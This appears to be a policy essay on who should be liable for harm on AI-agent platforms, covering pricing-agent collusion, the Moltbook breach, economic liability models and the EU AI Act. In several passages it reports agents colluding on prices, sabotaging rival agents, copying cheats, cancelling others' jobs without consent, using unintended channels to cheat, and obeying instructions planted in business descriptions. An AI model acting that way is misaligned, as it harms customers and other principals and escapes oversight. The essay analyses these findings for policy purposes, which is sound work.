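Economists studied how a marketplace's ranking affects prices before language-model agents became common. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) uses economic theory and simulations of pricing algorithms to examine platforms that reward price cuts with more exposure to customers. In the simple version of this rule, the platform steers customers towards the sellers who are currently cheapest, while a more complex version also takes sellers' past prices into account.

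In theory, such rules can greatly benefit customers even if sellers are infinitely patient and want to collude. In the simulations, the gains sometimes required the more complex version, which ranks sellers based on their past behaviour. Without it, algorithms could take turns attracting customers and share the profits. Johnson and colleagues found that this ranking disrupted the rotation and led to low prices, but it requires the platform to treat sellers unequally. The simulations also used specialised pricing programs, which, unlike language-model agents, cannot discuss strategy or read a written rule.

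*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes earlier research by Fish and colleagues in which language-model agents charged more than the competitive price although nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in the agents' instructions substantially altered how much more they charged.

Closing private channels may not stop agents from coordinating prices. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents sold goods, all paying the same wholesale price. With a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers. Customers need such a list to compare prices, so an operator can't simply remove it.

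*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether enforcement works better than a written ban. Two agents acted as firms that repeatedly decided how much of several products to supply. They could collude by specialising in different products to reduce competition between them. The experiment used six combinations of models and 90 runs under each of three sets of rules.

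With no special rules, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs. Adding a written prohibition to the agents' instructions did not reliably improve on this. The third set of rules included a published list of sanctions and ways to return to good standing. One program searched the market's results for evidence of collusion, and another applied the listed sanctions and kept a permanent log. Severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs, although the software never directly altered the firms' decisions. The list, the detection and the sanctions were tested together, so we can't tell from this experiment how much each contributed.

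Written bans sometimes work. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that a plain instruction to avoid collusion lowered the prices GPT-5-mini agents charged. That experiment used a different market and different models, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. A ban takes almost no effort to add, so an operator might as well include one, but it would be unwise to rely on it without checking prices.

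An operator can't count on a mixture of models to keep prices competitive either. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes earlier research by another team, in which mixing different language models did not reliably disrupt collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, pairing a larger model with a smaller one could reinforce collusion, with the larger model setting a high price and the smaller one following.

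### Moltbook

The agent-only network Moltbook is a case from outside the laboratory. Its rules allowed agents to post, comment, mention each other and vote in forums on particular topics. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reported over two million registered agents.

The security company Wiz found a serious hole in the site, which Reuters reported on February 2, 2026 (cited in *Let There Be Claws*, 2026). An exposed database revealed millions of API keys and any human could control the network, according to the title and address of Wiz's own report, listed in *Form Without Function* (2026). An API key works like a password for software, so someone who has an agent's key may be able to act in its name. Because of this hole and the setting that let anyone rewrite existing posts, an agent could not trust that a message came from its apparent author or still had its original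 wording.

This could happen without any agent misbehaving, and better training would not have prevented it. An agent's owner could have withdrawn it from the site, and a model developer could have made its models less likely to act on what they read there. But only someone with control of Moltbook's database could fix the vulnerability. Meta probably has that control now, because it bought Moltbook in March 2026, according to another Reuters report listed in *Form Without Function*.

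Moltbook is good evidence that one platform's settings can expose a very large number of agents and their owners at once, but poor evidence about how agents influence each other. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) questions whether the activity there was meaningfully social, and suggests that much of it may have been a shallow imitation of human conversation. The security hole also means that people could have written some of the posts that appeared to come from agents.

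### Would better models make the rules matter less?

One objection is that these problems reflect immature models, so model developers will solve them and platform rules will lose their importance. Some evidence supports this. When Vaid showed Claude Opus 5.5 a record with an accepted cheat, the model reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so no change to the record could have raised the reporting rate.

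Anthropic found a similar improvement in how agents handle conflict. It told three agents to translate the same program into three programming languages, without telling them about each other. The agents soon began to sabotage each other, for example by disabling accounts and writing scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. Most of the 120 runs each with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement, while 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. The set-up was the same each time, so the difference came from the model.

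Other results count against the objection. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news task, so a developer that saw only one of these results would have predicted the other badly. Vaid also cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, the reverse of what Vaid's own comparison of Claude and OpenAI models would suggest. Anthropic's most capable models usually made peace in the end, but they often locked the other agents out first.

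Good behaviour by each agent may also not be enough. In the shared-budget scenarios of Paliskara and colleagues, agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Opus 5 agents never did, but teams of them achieved less than half as much as a single coordinator. No agent in those teams took charge of deciding which jobs mattered most. Similarly, an agent can't respect a request that arrives after it has placed the order.

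A marketplace that admits other people's agents can't assume that they all run on the best model available, because cheaper or older agents will probably remain common as long as they save their owners money. Bansal and colleagues let businesses plant fake instructions and false claims in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every attempt, but GPT-4o was vulnerable, and the fake instructions often diverted all payments to the business that had planted them.

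Better models should reduce the need for rules that compensate for dishonest or gullible agents. Better models are less likely to replace rules about scarce resources, late messages or conflicting instructions from different owners. In those cases, each agent lacks information or authority that the platform could provide.

### How far do simulations apply to real platforms?

A second objection, which is largely correct, is that most of this evidence comes from artificial settings and so can't show how large the effects would be in practice. Srinivasan and colleagues chose programming tasks on which earlier research had found that teams were less safe, and gave the agents incompatible goals. Customers in Magentic Marketplace bought only once, so a business could not lose future sales by disappointing them. On a real platform, reviews, refunds and human managers might catch many of the same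 failures.

Reid and colleagues point out that software is an unusual field for agents because programs can check the results and errors surface quickly. Coding experiments may therefore be a poor guide to work in law or long-term planning, where mistakes can go unnoticed for longer. Anthropic also expects agents in real use to behave with more variety than its test agents did, because they will have different models, instructions and histories. This could make some harms from identical behaviour less severe than in its experiments.

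Simulations can also understate harm. Few of these experiments included a determined attacker, and real agents may interact for months. Cost limits what researchers can try. Running the 74 scenarios in Paliskara and colleagues' public benchmark once with an Opus 5 team takes about 3.4 billion tokens, the units of text a model processes.

Some evidence suggests that the underlying behaviour also occurs outside simulations. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes recent cases in which agents at AI companies coordinated through channels that nobody had intended them to use. Some cited other agents' actions as a reason to continue. Anderson cautions that it is unclear how strong this influence was, because the agents that found the hidden channel had probably already been looking for ways to cheat. Older kinds of software have also interacted badly in real markets,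 as in the 2010 Flash Crash, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords, is another alleged example. None of these cases included a comparison with a different rule, so they can't show how much harm a different rule would have prevented.

The experiments show that changing a rule can greatly change what the same models do, and that plausible precautions can fail. But a regulator can't use them to determine how many losses a particular rule would prevent each year. A court would also have difficulty deciding whether the rule caused the specific loss in front of it.

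Platform operators are best placed to produce better evidence because they control the rules and usually the records. For example, the operator of a group-ordering service could turn on the unread-message check for a random half of its orders and compare complaints and refunds between the two halves. Online companies routinely test prices and page designs this way.

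## The argument for making the platform operator responsible, and the objections

The argument that the law should make platform operators responsible for safety needs four premises beyond the fact that their rules can prevent harm: the operator can prevent the harm more cheaply than anyone else; it will not do so without a legal reason; penalties on other parties would not work, because those parties are out of reach or cannot pay; and the precautions cost less than the harm they prevent. Lawyers and economists developed these ideas for factories, accountants and websites. Each premise holds on only some agent platforms.

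### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

The first premise goes back to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) summarises his principle that if one party can avoid a harm more cheaply than another, it is efficient to make that party liable. Calabresi called this party the cheapest cost avoider.

Suppose that trading agents on a marketplace sometimes draw each other into ruinous deals, with an expected harm of $10 million a year. (The figures in this example are invented.) Model developers could train their models to trade more cautiously. Deployers could have employees check what their agents buy and sell. The platform operator could hold large trades briefly while software checks them for signs of trouble.

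| Who acts | Cost of the precaution | Harm prevented | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developers | $3m | $1m (10%) | −$2m |
| Deployers | $5m | $4m (40%) | −$1m |
| Platform operator | $1m | $6m (60%) | +$5m |

The hold is the only precaution that would save more than it costs. If model developers were liable for all the harm, they would pay $10 million in damages and change nothing, because spending $3 million on precautions would reduce the damages by only $1 million. Deployers would also pay the damages and change nothing. A fully liable platform operator would spend $1 million on the hold and pay $4 million for the remaining harm, so the combined cost of harm and precautions would fall from $10 million to $5 million. Without liability, the platform operator has no financial reason to use the hold, which would cost it $1 million and save it nothing.

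If the parties could bargain at no cost, it might not matter whom the law makes liable. Model developers facing a $10 million bill could pay the platform operator to introduce the hold, which would save them $6 million. The economist Ronald Coase argued that parties who can bargain at no cost will reach such deals by themselves. An insurer and the vendor of its orchestration software could do this. A deal is less likely on a marketplace with several model developers and thousands of deployers, because each would prefer the others to pay.

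People who think the risk originates in the model would hold its developer responsible. An agent that obeys instructions planted in a product description does so largely because of its training, and the same model may run on thousands of platforms, so fixing the model once could be far cheaper than adding a filter to every platform. The objection is right for harms like this one, where the model developer is probably the cheapest cost avoider. But the source of a risk is not always the cheapest place to control it. For example, an agent cannot learn from training how much of a shared allowance the other agents have already used.

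The International Center for Law & Economics' *A Law & Economics Approach to Social-Media Regulation* raises a similar objection about social media, arguing that users are usually the least-cost avoiders and platforms only sometimes are. Deployers of agents are often in the same position as those users. For example, a company knows better than any marketplace how much its purchasing agent should be able to spend. Regulators would therefore have to identify the least-cost avoider separately for each harm, and the answer depends on real-world costs that the experiments described earlier did not measure.

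### Would the platform operator act anyway?

If customers keep losing money on a marketplace, they will leave, and the marketplace will lose their fees. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued more generally in a 2010 article that manufacturers of widely sold consumer products have good reason to invest in safety even without product liability, because buyers pay more for safer goods. Amazon has cited their article in court when arguing that it should not be liable for goods that other companies sell on its site.

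Spier and Van Loo think the argument is much weaker for platforms. The clearest case is harm to bystanders, who can't punish a platform operator by leaving. For example, agents on a marketplace might sell fake reviews that ruin a restaurant that has never used the marketplace. Harmful participants also pay fees, which the platform loses if it removes them. Customers can't easily see how carefully a platform screens its participants, so it gains little from screening them well. Even when customers are well informed, a company tends to set quality to suit people who are undecided about joining, and they may care less about safety than its regular customers do.

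Spier and Van Loo's argument also relies on human weaknesses such as impulsiveness and addiction. This part applies poorly to agents, which could read the terms of every marketplace before choosing one. However, an agent can use only the information that the platform operator publishes, and the customers' agents in Microsoft's simulated marketplace mostly took the first offer they saw.

The premise is weakest in a company workflow. An insurer whose agents pay a fraudulent claim loses its own money, so it already has a reason to fix the rules. It has less reason to fix them if the agents reject valid claims, because the policyholders bear the loss.

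Evidence that liability improves safety in practice is also thinner than the theory might suggest. Spier and Van Loo describe George Priest's study of many industries, which found no connection between the growth of product liability litigation and accident rates. Smaller studies of aircraft, cars and childhood vaccines found no clear effect either. These studies don't show that liability fails, because regulation and other influences on accidents may have changed during the same years. But making platform operators liable may not reduce harm as neatly as it does in the example.

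### Wrongdoers who are out of reach

When an agent causes harm because its builder designed it to cheat, the builder is the cheapest cost avoider, since not cheating costs nothing. Holding the builder liable would be enough if victims could find the builder and the builder could pay. But the builder may be one anonymous person with a cryptocurrency wallet. Someone with $10,000 who risks causing a $1 million loss can lose at most $10,000 in court. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986, and Spier and Van Loo explain that such people take too few precautions and too many risks.

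Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined when the law should impose what he called gatekeeper liability, which falls on private parties who can disrupt others' misconduct by withholding their cooperation. An accountant, for example, could stop a client's fraud by refusing to approve the accounts. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, lists Kraakman's four conditions for this liability. The table applies them to the three main types of agent platform. The verdicts are rough judgements, and individual platforms will differ.

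| Kraakman's condition | Company workflow | Marketplace | Open network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practicable penalties cannot deter serious misconduct | Seldom true, since the firm owns the agents and is easy to sue | True for small, foreign or anonymous builders | Usually true, since owners may be untraceable |
| The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to step in | True mainly when customers or outsiders bear the loss | Partly true, since bad agents drive away trade but also pay fees | Often true, since extra accounts make the site look popular |
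| The gatekeeper can and will stop misconduct reliably, whatever alternatives wrongdoers have | True | True if banned agents can't return under new names or move to a rival | Doubtful if new accounts are cheap |
| The law can induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at reasonable cost | True, since the firm can keep full records | Likely for payments, less so for what agents say | Uncertain, and worse as the site grows |

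The last condition depends on what kind of gatekeeping the law requires. Kraakman distinguishes bouncers, who turn away people who fail simple criteria, from chaperones, who monitor a client throughout a long relationship. A marketplace acts as a bouncer when it checks an agent's identity at admission and as a chaperone when it monitors every negotiation. Zittrain doubts that online services could act as chaperones against defamation, because they would have to judge the truth of whatever their users post. For an agent marketplace, checking whether a payment exceeds a limit is much easier than deciding whether one agent's sales pitch misled another.

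Kraakman's conditions fit marketplaces that deal with dishonest builders fairly well. His theory fits interaction harm badly, because it depends on there being a wrongdoer whom the gatekeeper could turn away. When a team of well-behaved agents exhausts a shared allowance, there is nobody to exclude. The platform operator's own rule is at fault, so the case for holding the operator responsible is simpler, because it would answer for its own conduct rather than somebody else's. Gatekeepers usually don't benefit from the misconduct they could prevent, as Laidlaw (2010) notes in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, but a marketplace that takes a fee from every trade does.

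### How much of the harm should the platform operator pay for?

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a platform that connects firms with users. In an agent marketplace, the firms would be builders who offer their agents' services. Some builders are harmful and the rest are safe. Each builder knows whether it is harmful, but the platform operator does not.

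A harmful builder gains G from each interaction and causes harm D with probability Q. A safe builder gains a smaller amount, g, and causes the same harm with a lower probability, q. An interaction with a safe builder is worth more than its expected harm, while one with a harmful builder is worth less. The platform operator sets a fee for each interaction and decides how hard to screen builders. More screening catches a larger share of harmful builders, but each further improvement costs more than the last. When harm occurs, a court orders the builder to pay B and the platform operator to pay P, which together can't exceed D.

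The results depend on whether the fee alone can keep harmful builders out. This requires safe builders to gain more from joining than harmful ones do, after both allow for the damages they expect to pay. The two types gain equally when B reaches a threshold T:

T = (G − g) / (Q − q)

Below the threshold, harmful builders gain more than safe ones, so any fee high enough to drive them away would drive away the safe builders first. The platform operator can then keep harmful builders out only by screening. Above the threshold, the operator can keep them out by raising the fee.

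Suppose, using invented numbers, that the harm is $100. Harmful builders gain $40 per interaction and cause harm half the time, so each interaction costs society $10 on average. Safe builders gain $20 and cause harm 10% of the time, so each interaction leaves society $10 better off on average. The threshold is then $50. Now suppose that builders can't pay any damages. The platform operator charges $20 per interaction, the most that safe builders will accept. Without liability, it also earns $20 from every interaction with a harmful builder, so it has no reason to screen builders.

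Making it pay the full $100 would go too far, according to the model. Each harmful interaction would cost it $50 in expected damages and bring in a fee of $20, a loss of $30 when society loses only $10. It would therefore spend too much on screening. Hua and Spier's formula for the best payment, when B is at or below the threshold, is:

P = D − B − (1 − q/Q) × (T − B)

With these numbers, the best payment is $60. Expected damages are then $30 per harmful interaction, and the platform operator's loss is $10, the same as society's. The table shows how the result changes when builders can pay more, assuming one builder in ten is harmful.

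| What a builder pays per $100 of harm | What the platform operator does without liability | Best payment by the platform operator |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | Admits harmful builders and doesn't screen | $60 |
| $25 | Admits harmful builders and doesn't screen | $55 |
| $52 | Admits harmful builders and doesn't screen | Anything from $13.60 to $48 |
| $60 | Sets a fee that keeps harmful builders out | None needed |

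In the third row, a fee of $14.80 would keep the safe builders and drive out the harmful ones. A platform operator without liability earns more by charging $14 and keeping both groups. Liability of at least $13.60 makes the $14.80 fee more profitable. In the last row, builders face enough liability themselves, so platform liability adds nothing.

The case for less than full liability depends on counting a harmful builder's gains as a benefit to society, as Hua and Spier do. This is reasonable for a careless seller with a useful product, but much less so for a fraudster. If those gains counted for nothing, each harmful interaction in the example would cost society $50, and even full liability would lead to too little screening.

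So far, users have had no choice but to deal with a builder. When they can refuse, as on a retail marketplace, the expected harm lowers what they will pay, which reduces the fees the platform operator can charge and gives the operator a stronger reason to screen. Suppose that builders can't pay and that users take half of the harm into account. If users can also see how hard the operator screens, the best payment falls from $60 to $20. If they take at least 60% of the harm into account, it falls to zero, and any liability would be useless or counterproductive.

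Liability is still useful if customers can't see how carefully the platform operator screens, because the operator could promise careful screening, collect higher fees and then cut the screening budget. The best payment in the example is then about $55 when customers take half of the harm into account, and still between $44 and $50 when they take all of it into account. Outside audits with published results might replace some liability if customers or their agents use them.

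Platform operators could also charge a non-refundable application fee. In the example with builders who can't pay, a $20 application fee and no fee per interaction would deter every harmful builder if screening caught slightly more than half of the harmful builders who applied. Without screening, the fee would not work, because harmful builders could easily recover it. Hua and Spier find that a platform operator without liability would not charge such a fee, since it profits from admitting everyone.

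The model explains well when a marketplace will tolerate bad participants. It leaves out interaction harm, because in the model a safe builder's agent stays safe whatever the other agents do. When safe agents harm each other by reacting to the same signal, excluding one type of builder doesn't solve the problem, and the formula can't be used to work out how much the platform operator should pay.

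### When precautions block honest trade

The first version of the trading example assumed that the hold stopped only harmful deals. Now suppose that it also blocks honest trades that would have been worth $7 million a year to the traders and the platform operator. Society avoids $6 million of harm but spends $1 million on the hold and loses the $7 million from honest trades, so it ends up $2 million worse off.

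The platform operator loses only $0.7 million of that $7 million, in fees. If it is fully liable for the harm, the hold saves it $6 million in damages and costs it $1.7 million, a gain of $4.3 million. It would therefore introduce the hold even though society would be better off without it. Over-exclusion of this kind can happen without a mistake or a hostile motive, because the operator is liable for the harm it allows but doesn't bear most of the loss when it prevents something good.

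Reducing the platform operator's share of the liability could help. If it paid 25% of the harm, the hold would save it $1.5 million, so it would use the hold in the first version, where the hold costs $1 million, but not in the second, where it costs $1.7 million. But a court would need to know a great deal to choose that percentage, and the reduced share would also discourage other precautions. For example, an operator paying 25% would reject a $2 million measure that prevented $6 million of harm without blocking any honest trade.

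Hua and Spier seem to reach the opposite conclusion, finding that the best level of platform liability rises when screening sometimes blocks safe builders by mistake. The difference arises because, in their model, the platform operator's fee captures everything a safe builder gains, so a wrongful block is expensive for the operator. In the earlier example with a $60 payment, blocking a safe interaction costs the operator $14 (the $20 fee minus $6 in expected damages), while society loses only $10. If the fee were $2, the operator would gain $4 from the block, and society would still lose $10. Blocking too many safe builders is therefore a greater danger on marketplaces that take a small commission.

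Exclusion can also prevent useful agents from being built. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, model a user who wants an AI agent to act inside the user's account on a platform. If the platform can refuse agents at will, users and agent companies invest too little, because the platform could shut them out after they have spent the money. If users have a protected right to bring any agent, agent companies invest too little in safety, because other people bear some of the harm. Zhang and Xu propose that a platform should have to admit agents that meet verifiable requirements, such as clear authorisation and auditable records, but may refuse the rest. Their simulations illustrate the mechanism and don't estimate its effect on any real platform.

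If platform operators had to admit certified agents, liability would have to change as well. It would be unfair to make an operator pay for every loss caused by an agent it could not exclude. The operator could still be liable for the rules it controls, such as the limit on how much any agent can spend.

Another remedy is to give excluded builders rights. Laidlaw criticises traditional gatekeeper theory for treating the people whose access is controlled mainly as a source of misconduct and paying little attention to their rights. If the platform operator in the example had to compensate honest traders for everything the hold cost them, it would pay $8 million to avoid $6 million in damages, so it would drop the hold. A right to be told the reasons for exclusion and to appeal quickly would be easier to provide than compensation. It would also help expose platform operators that use safety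 as a pretext for shutting out rivals' agents.

### Strict liability or negligence

Under strict liability, the platform operator pays for harm even if it was careful. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Spier and Van Loo explain that both rules can lead to the right precautions if courts set the damages and the standard of care correctly. The rules are no longer equivalent when the hold also blocks honest trades, because the damages for harmful trades don't include the honest traders' losses.

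Suppose the platform operator could also choose a narrow hold that applies only to the largest trades. It costs the same $1 million to run, prevents $4 million of harm and destroys $1 million of honest trade, including $0.1 million in fees. The table compares total costs, counting the remaining harm. The last column assumes that a court regards the narrow hold as reasonable care and makes a careless platform operator pay for all the harm.

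| Choice | Cost to society | Cost to the platform operator under strict liability | Cost to the platform operator under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hold | $10m | $10m | $10m |
| Narrow hold | $8m | $7.1m | $1.1m |
| Broad hold | $12m | $5.7m | $1.7m |

The narrow hold is best for society, and the platform operator chooses it under negligence but chooses the broad hold under strict liability. This supports the legal scholar Assaf Hamdani's argument, cited by Zittrain, that strict liability would make online gatekeepers too restrictive. Negligence loses this advantage if the court ignores honest trade and demands the broad hold.

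Under strict liability, the platform operator pays for whatever harm remains, so it has a reason to look for precautions that no court has thought of and to close a marketplace that does more harm than good. In the first version of the example, the hold costs $1 million and leaves $4 million of harm. If the marketplace were worth only $3 million a year in total to its users, society would be better off without it. Under negligence, a careful platform operator would pay nothing for the remaining harm and might keep the marketplace running.

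The choice between negligence and strict liability also affects how many people use a platform. In *Platform Liability Rules*, Hua and Spier (2023) find that the effect depends on whether consumers pay for access. Negligence attracts more consumers when they pay and the victims are bystanders. When access is free and the victims are consumers, strict liability attracts more, presumably because the promise of compensation appeals to them. More users bring more benefits and more opportunities for harm, so neither rule is better merely because it makes a platform larger.

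Whichever rule applies, courts should judge a platform operator by what it could have done rather than by what it was already doing. In the 1990s, US courts treated an online service that screened its users' posts as more responsible for those posts than a service that supposedly did not. Spier and Van Loo call this a mistake because it gave services a reason not to screen.

Spier and Van Loo suggest that where harm is hard to detect, a platform could become liable only once it has received notice of the problem. This would suit a marketplace listing that repeatedly cheats customers, but it would do little about a chain of trades that is over in seconds. The platform operator needs to have limits on such trades in place beforehand.

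### Sole, shared or residual responsibility

Making the platform operator solely responsible is simple, since a victim doesn't have to work out which of several companies to sue. But it can give everyone else less reason to be careful. Suppose that, once the hold is in place, model developers could fix a weakness in their models for $0.2 million and prevent another $1 million of harm. If only the platform operator is liable, the developers would save nothing by making the fix.

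The platform operator could press model developers to fix safety flaws by refusing agents that run on models with those flaws. This works if the operator can tell which model an agent uses and if agent builders have good alternative models. A small marketplace is unlikely to influence a developer whose models most of its customers want.

Platform liability can also weaken agent builders' incentives. In an extension of Hua and Spier's model, builders can pay to make their agents less likely to turn out harmful, but this is worthwhile only if the platform's fee leaves safe builders some profit. When builders already bear most of the harm, extra liability for the platform can lead it to charge a fee that removes this profit. Hua and Spier also describe a model by Yuta Yasui in which customers who expect compensation from the platform care less about a seller's reputation, so sellers gain less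 from earning a good one.

Shared responsibility preserves more of these incentives but can dilute them. If the platform operator, model developers and deployers each paid a third of the harm, the hold would save the platform operator $2 million and cost it $1 million, while model developers would save about $0.33 million by spending $0.2 million. Both would therefore act. If ten parties split the harm equally, each precaution would cost the party taking it more than it saved that party. Negligence avoids this problem when courts can tell which precautions were reasonable, because a party that skips a worthwhile precaution can't count on careful parties to share the cost of the harm.

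Under residual responsibility, the platform operator pays only what the builder can't. This suits cases where a dishonest or careless builder causes the harm, and it keeps the builder liable for as much as it can pay. Hua and Spier's results support this approach, though often with the platform operator paying only part of the shortfall. In the earlier example, if the builder can pay $25 of a $100 loss, the best payment from the platform operator is $55, which leaves the victim $20 short. A builder might hide its money so that the platform operator has to pay, but the platform operator can require a deposit or insurance as a condition of admission.

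Purely residual liability could leave victims of interaction harm with nothing, because if no builder was at fault, there may be no primary debt for the platform operator to cover. For this kind of harm, it makes more sense to hold the operator liable in its own right if it failed to adopt a reasonable rule, such as a quota for a shared allowance.

It is better to make model developers liable for weaknesses they could have fixed at reasonable cost than to make them responsible for everything. Large developers can usually afford to pay, so full responsibility would compensate victims, but it would prevent no harm in the trading example. Developers would also be paying for losses on platforms they can't see or change, and they might respond by refusing to supply smaller platforms.

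### Small platform operators

Some precautions cost about as much on a small platform as on a large one. On a marketplace with a twentieth of the trade, the hold might cost $1 million in software and staff but would prevent only about $0.3 million of harm. A negligence standard could allow for this, since skipping a precaution that costs more than it saves isn't careless, but a detailed regulatory duty that applied to every platform would not. Hua and Spier argue that uniform safety standards are hard to write for very different platforms, and that liability makes use of what each operator knows about its own business. Laidlaw similarly warns against giving a family blogger the same responsibilities as a news site with millions of visitors.

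However, exempting all small platform operators would defeat part of the purpose of liability. Kraakman's third condition requires gatekeepers to be effective even when wrongdoers have alternatives, but a dishonest builder could move to an exempt marketplace. Small operators may also be judgment-proof. The threat of $10 million in damages does little to deter a company with $50,000 in the bank, so liability is weakest on some of the platforms that dishonest builders would prefer.

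For these companies, a few inexpensive duties enforced in advance, such as setting a spending limit for each agent, could achieve more than the threat of a lawsuit. More expensive duties could depend on how much money passes through the platform rather than how many people it employs, because three people with good software can run a marketplace large enough to cause serious losses.

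## The platform operator under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, before AI agents were in wide use, and it has no category for the party that writes the rules of an agent platform. Most of its duties fall on providers and deployers of AI systems. Some platform operators are providers or deployers because they supply AI or use it to run the platform. Operators that set their rules in ordinary software and contract terms are probably neither.

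### Provider, deployer or neither

Article 3(3), as reproduced by Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then uses its own name or brand to place the system on the market or put it into service, even if it charges nothing. Article 3(4) defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. Article 3(8) uses "operator" as a collective term for providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. Running a platform doesn't by itself make a company an "operator" under the Act.

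A company can hold one of these roles only in relation to an AI system, which Article 3(1) defines as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as recommendations or decisions. A model that divides work among agents or ranks job applicants meets this definition. A spending cap probably doesn't, because a person has fixed the result in advance. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that the Act doesn't cover every software application. A platform operator could therefore impose a cap on thousands of agents without providing any AI system.

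The platform operator does not seem to be a deployer of the agents it hosts, though one could argue otherwise because it can exclude or halt them. On a marketplace, the owners choose what their agents try to achieve, and being able to stop an agent is not the same as using it.

A platform operator might also be a provider because it "has one developed". *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that it takes careful analysis to decide how much control makes a company a provider when it outsources development. A marketplace that commissions a matching model from a contractor and offers it under its own brand is clearly a provider. A marketplace that publishes technical requirements for the agents it admits probably hasn't had those agents developed, even if builders design them to meet the requirements.

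### Most duties apply only to high-risk systems

Providers and deployers have few duties under the Act unless their system is high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, certain regulated products that need a third-party assessment. It is also high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas including employment, education, critical infrastructure and access to essential services. The list of uses within each area is exhaustive, although the Commission can amend it. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt conclude that most agents are AI systems but are not necessarily high-risk.

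A marketplace where agents trade research reports or computing time would therefore usually fall outside the main duties, even if a chain of bad trades cost its users millions. The classification depends on what the provider intends the system for, however large the possible loss.

Providers can't avoid the high-risk category just by excluding high-risk uses in their terms of service. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything, the European Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion also doesn't help if the provider's examples or advertising promote those uses. This could matter for vendors of orchestration software, who often sell to any industry.

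A few rules apply whatever the risk category. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* lists the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, along with the transparency duties in Article 50. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which are stricter for models that pose systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice for these developers lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies to evaluate. So the Act's framework addresses some interaction risks through the model developer, who usually can't see or change the platform where the agents interact.

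The high-risk rules don't apply yet because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation dates from 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The table gives the dates that matter most for agent platforms.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The transparency duties in Article 50 begin to apply |
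| 2 December 2026 | Article 50(2) begins to apply to certain content-generating systems that were on the market before August |
| 2 September 2027 | The Commission's guidance on monitoring after sale is due |
| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk rules begin to apply to Annex III uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules begin to apply to AI in regulated products |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the EU publishes them in its Official Journal. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one standard has come out so far, on quality management for organisations that provide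 AI systems.

### A hiring marketplace

Hiring is the clearest example of how the Act divides responsibility, because Annex III covers it and both employers and applicants could use agents. In a hiring marketplace, employers' agents might advertise jobs, assess applicants and negotiate pay, while applicants' agents look for openings, answer questions and bargain. Both groups would get their agents from various builders. The platform operator would decide who may join, how applications reach employers' agents, how long an offer stays open and what gets recorded.

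An employer's agent that scores job applicants is high-risk under the European Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026. The score only has to appreciably influence the hiring decision. The agent would still be high-risk if a recruiter approved every shortlist. The agent's builder is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

The applicant's agent is probably not high-risk. The Commission excludes from this category tools that improve a candidate's CV or find suitable vacancies, because the candidate controls them and alone receives their recommendations. Unlike those tools, an agent that negotiates sends messages to the employer's agent, which could affect who is hired, but it doesn't choose between applicants. The applicant isn't a deployer, because they are acting privately.

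The platform operator's position depends on which tasks it performs with AI. The table applies the draft guidelines to things it might do. The last row is a judgement based on the definition of an AI system.

| What the marketplace's software does | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Ranks applicants for employers | High-risk |
| Uses personal profiles to decide who sees a job advertisement | High-risk |
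| Ranks vacancies for an applicant who asked for help, and shows the result to nobody else | Not high-risk |
| Checks an applicant's professional licence against an official register | Exempt as a narrow procedural task |
| Schedules interviews | Exempt as a narrow procedural task |
| Passes on applications in order of arrival | Probably not an AI system |

In the first two rows, an operator that offers the system under its own name is a provider, and its duties include risk management, human oversight and monitoring after sale. If it uses a vendor's ranking system under the vendor's name, it is more likely a deployer. An operator that performs only the task in the last row is neither a provider nor a deployer.

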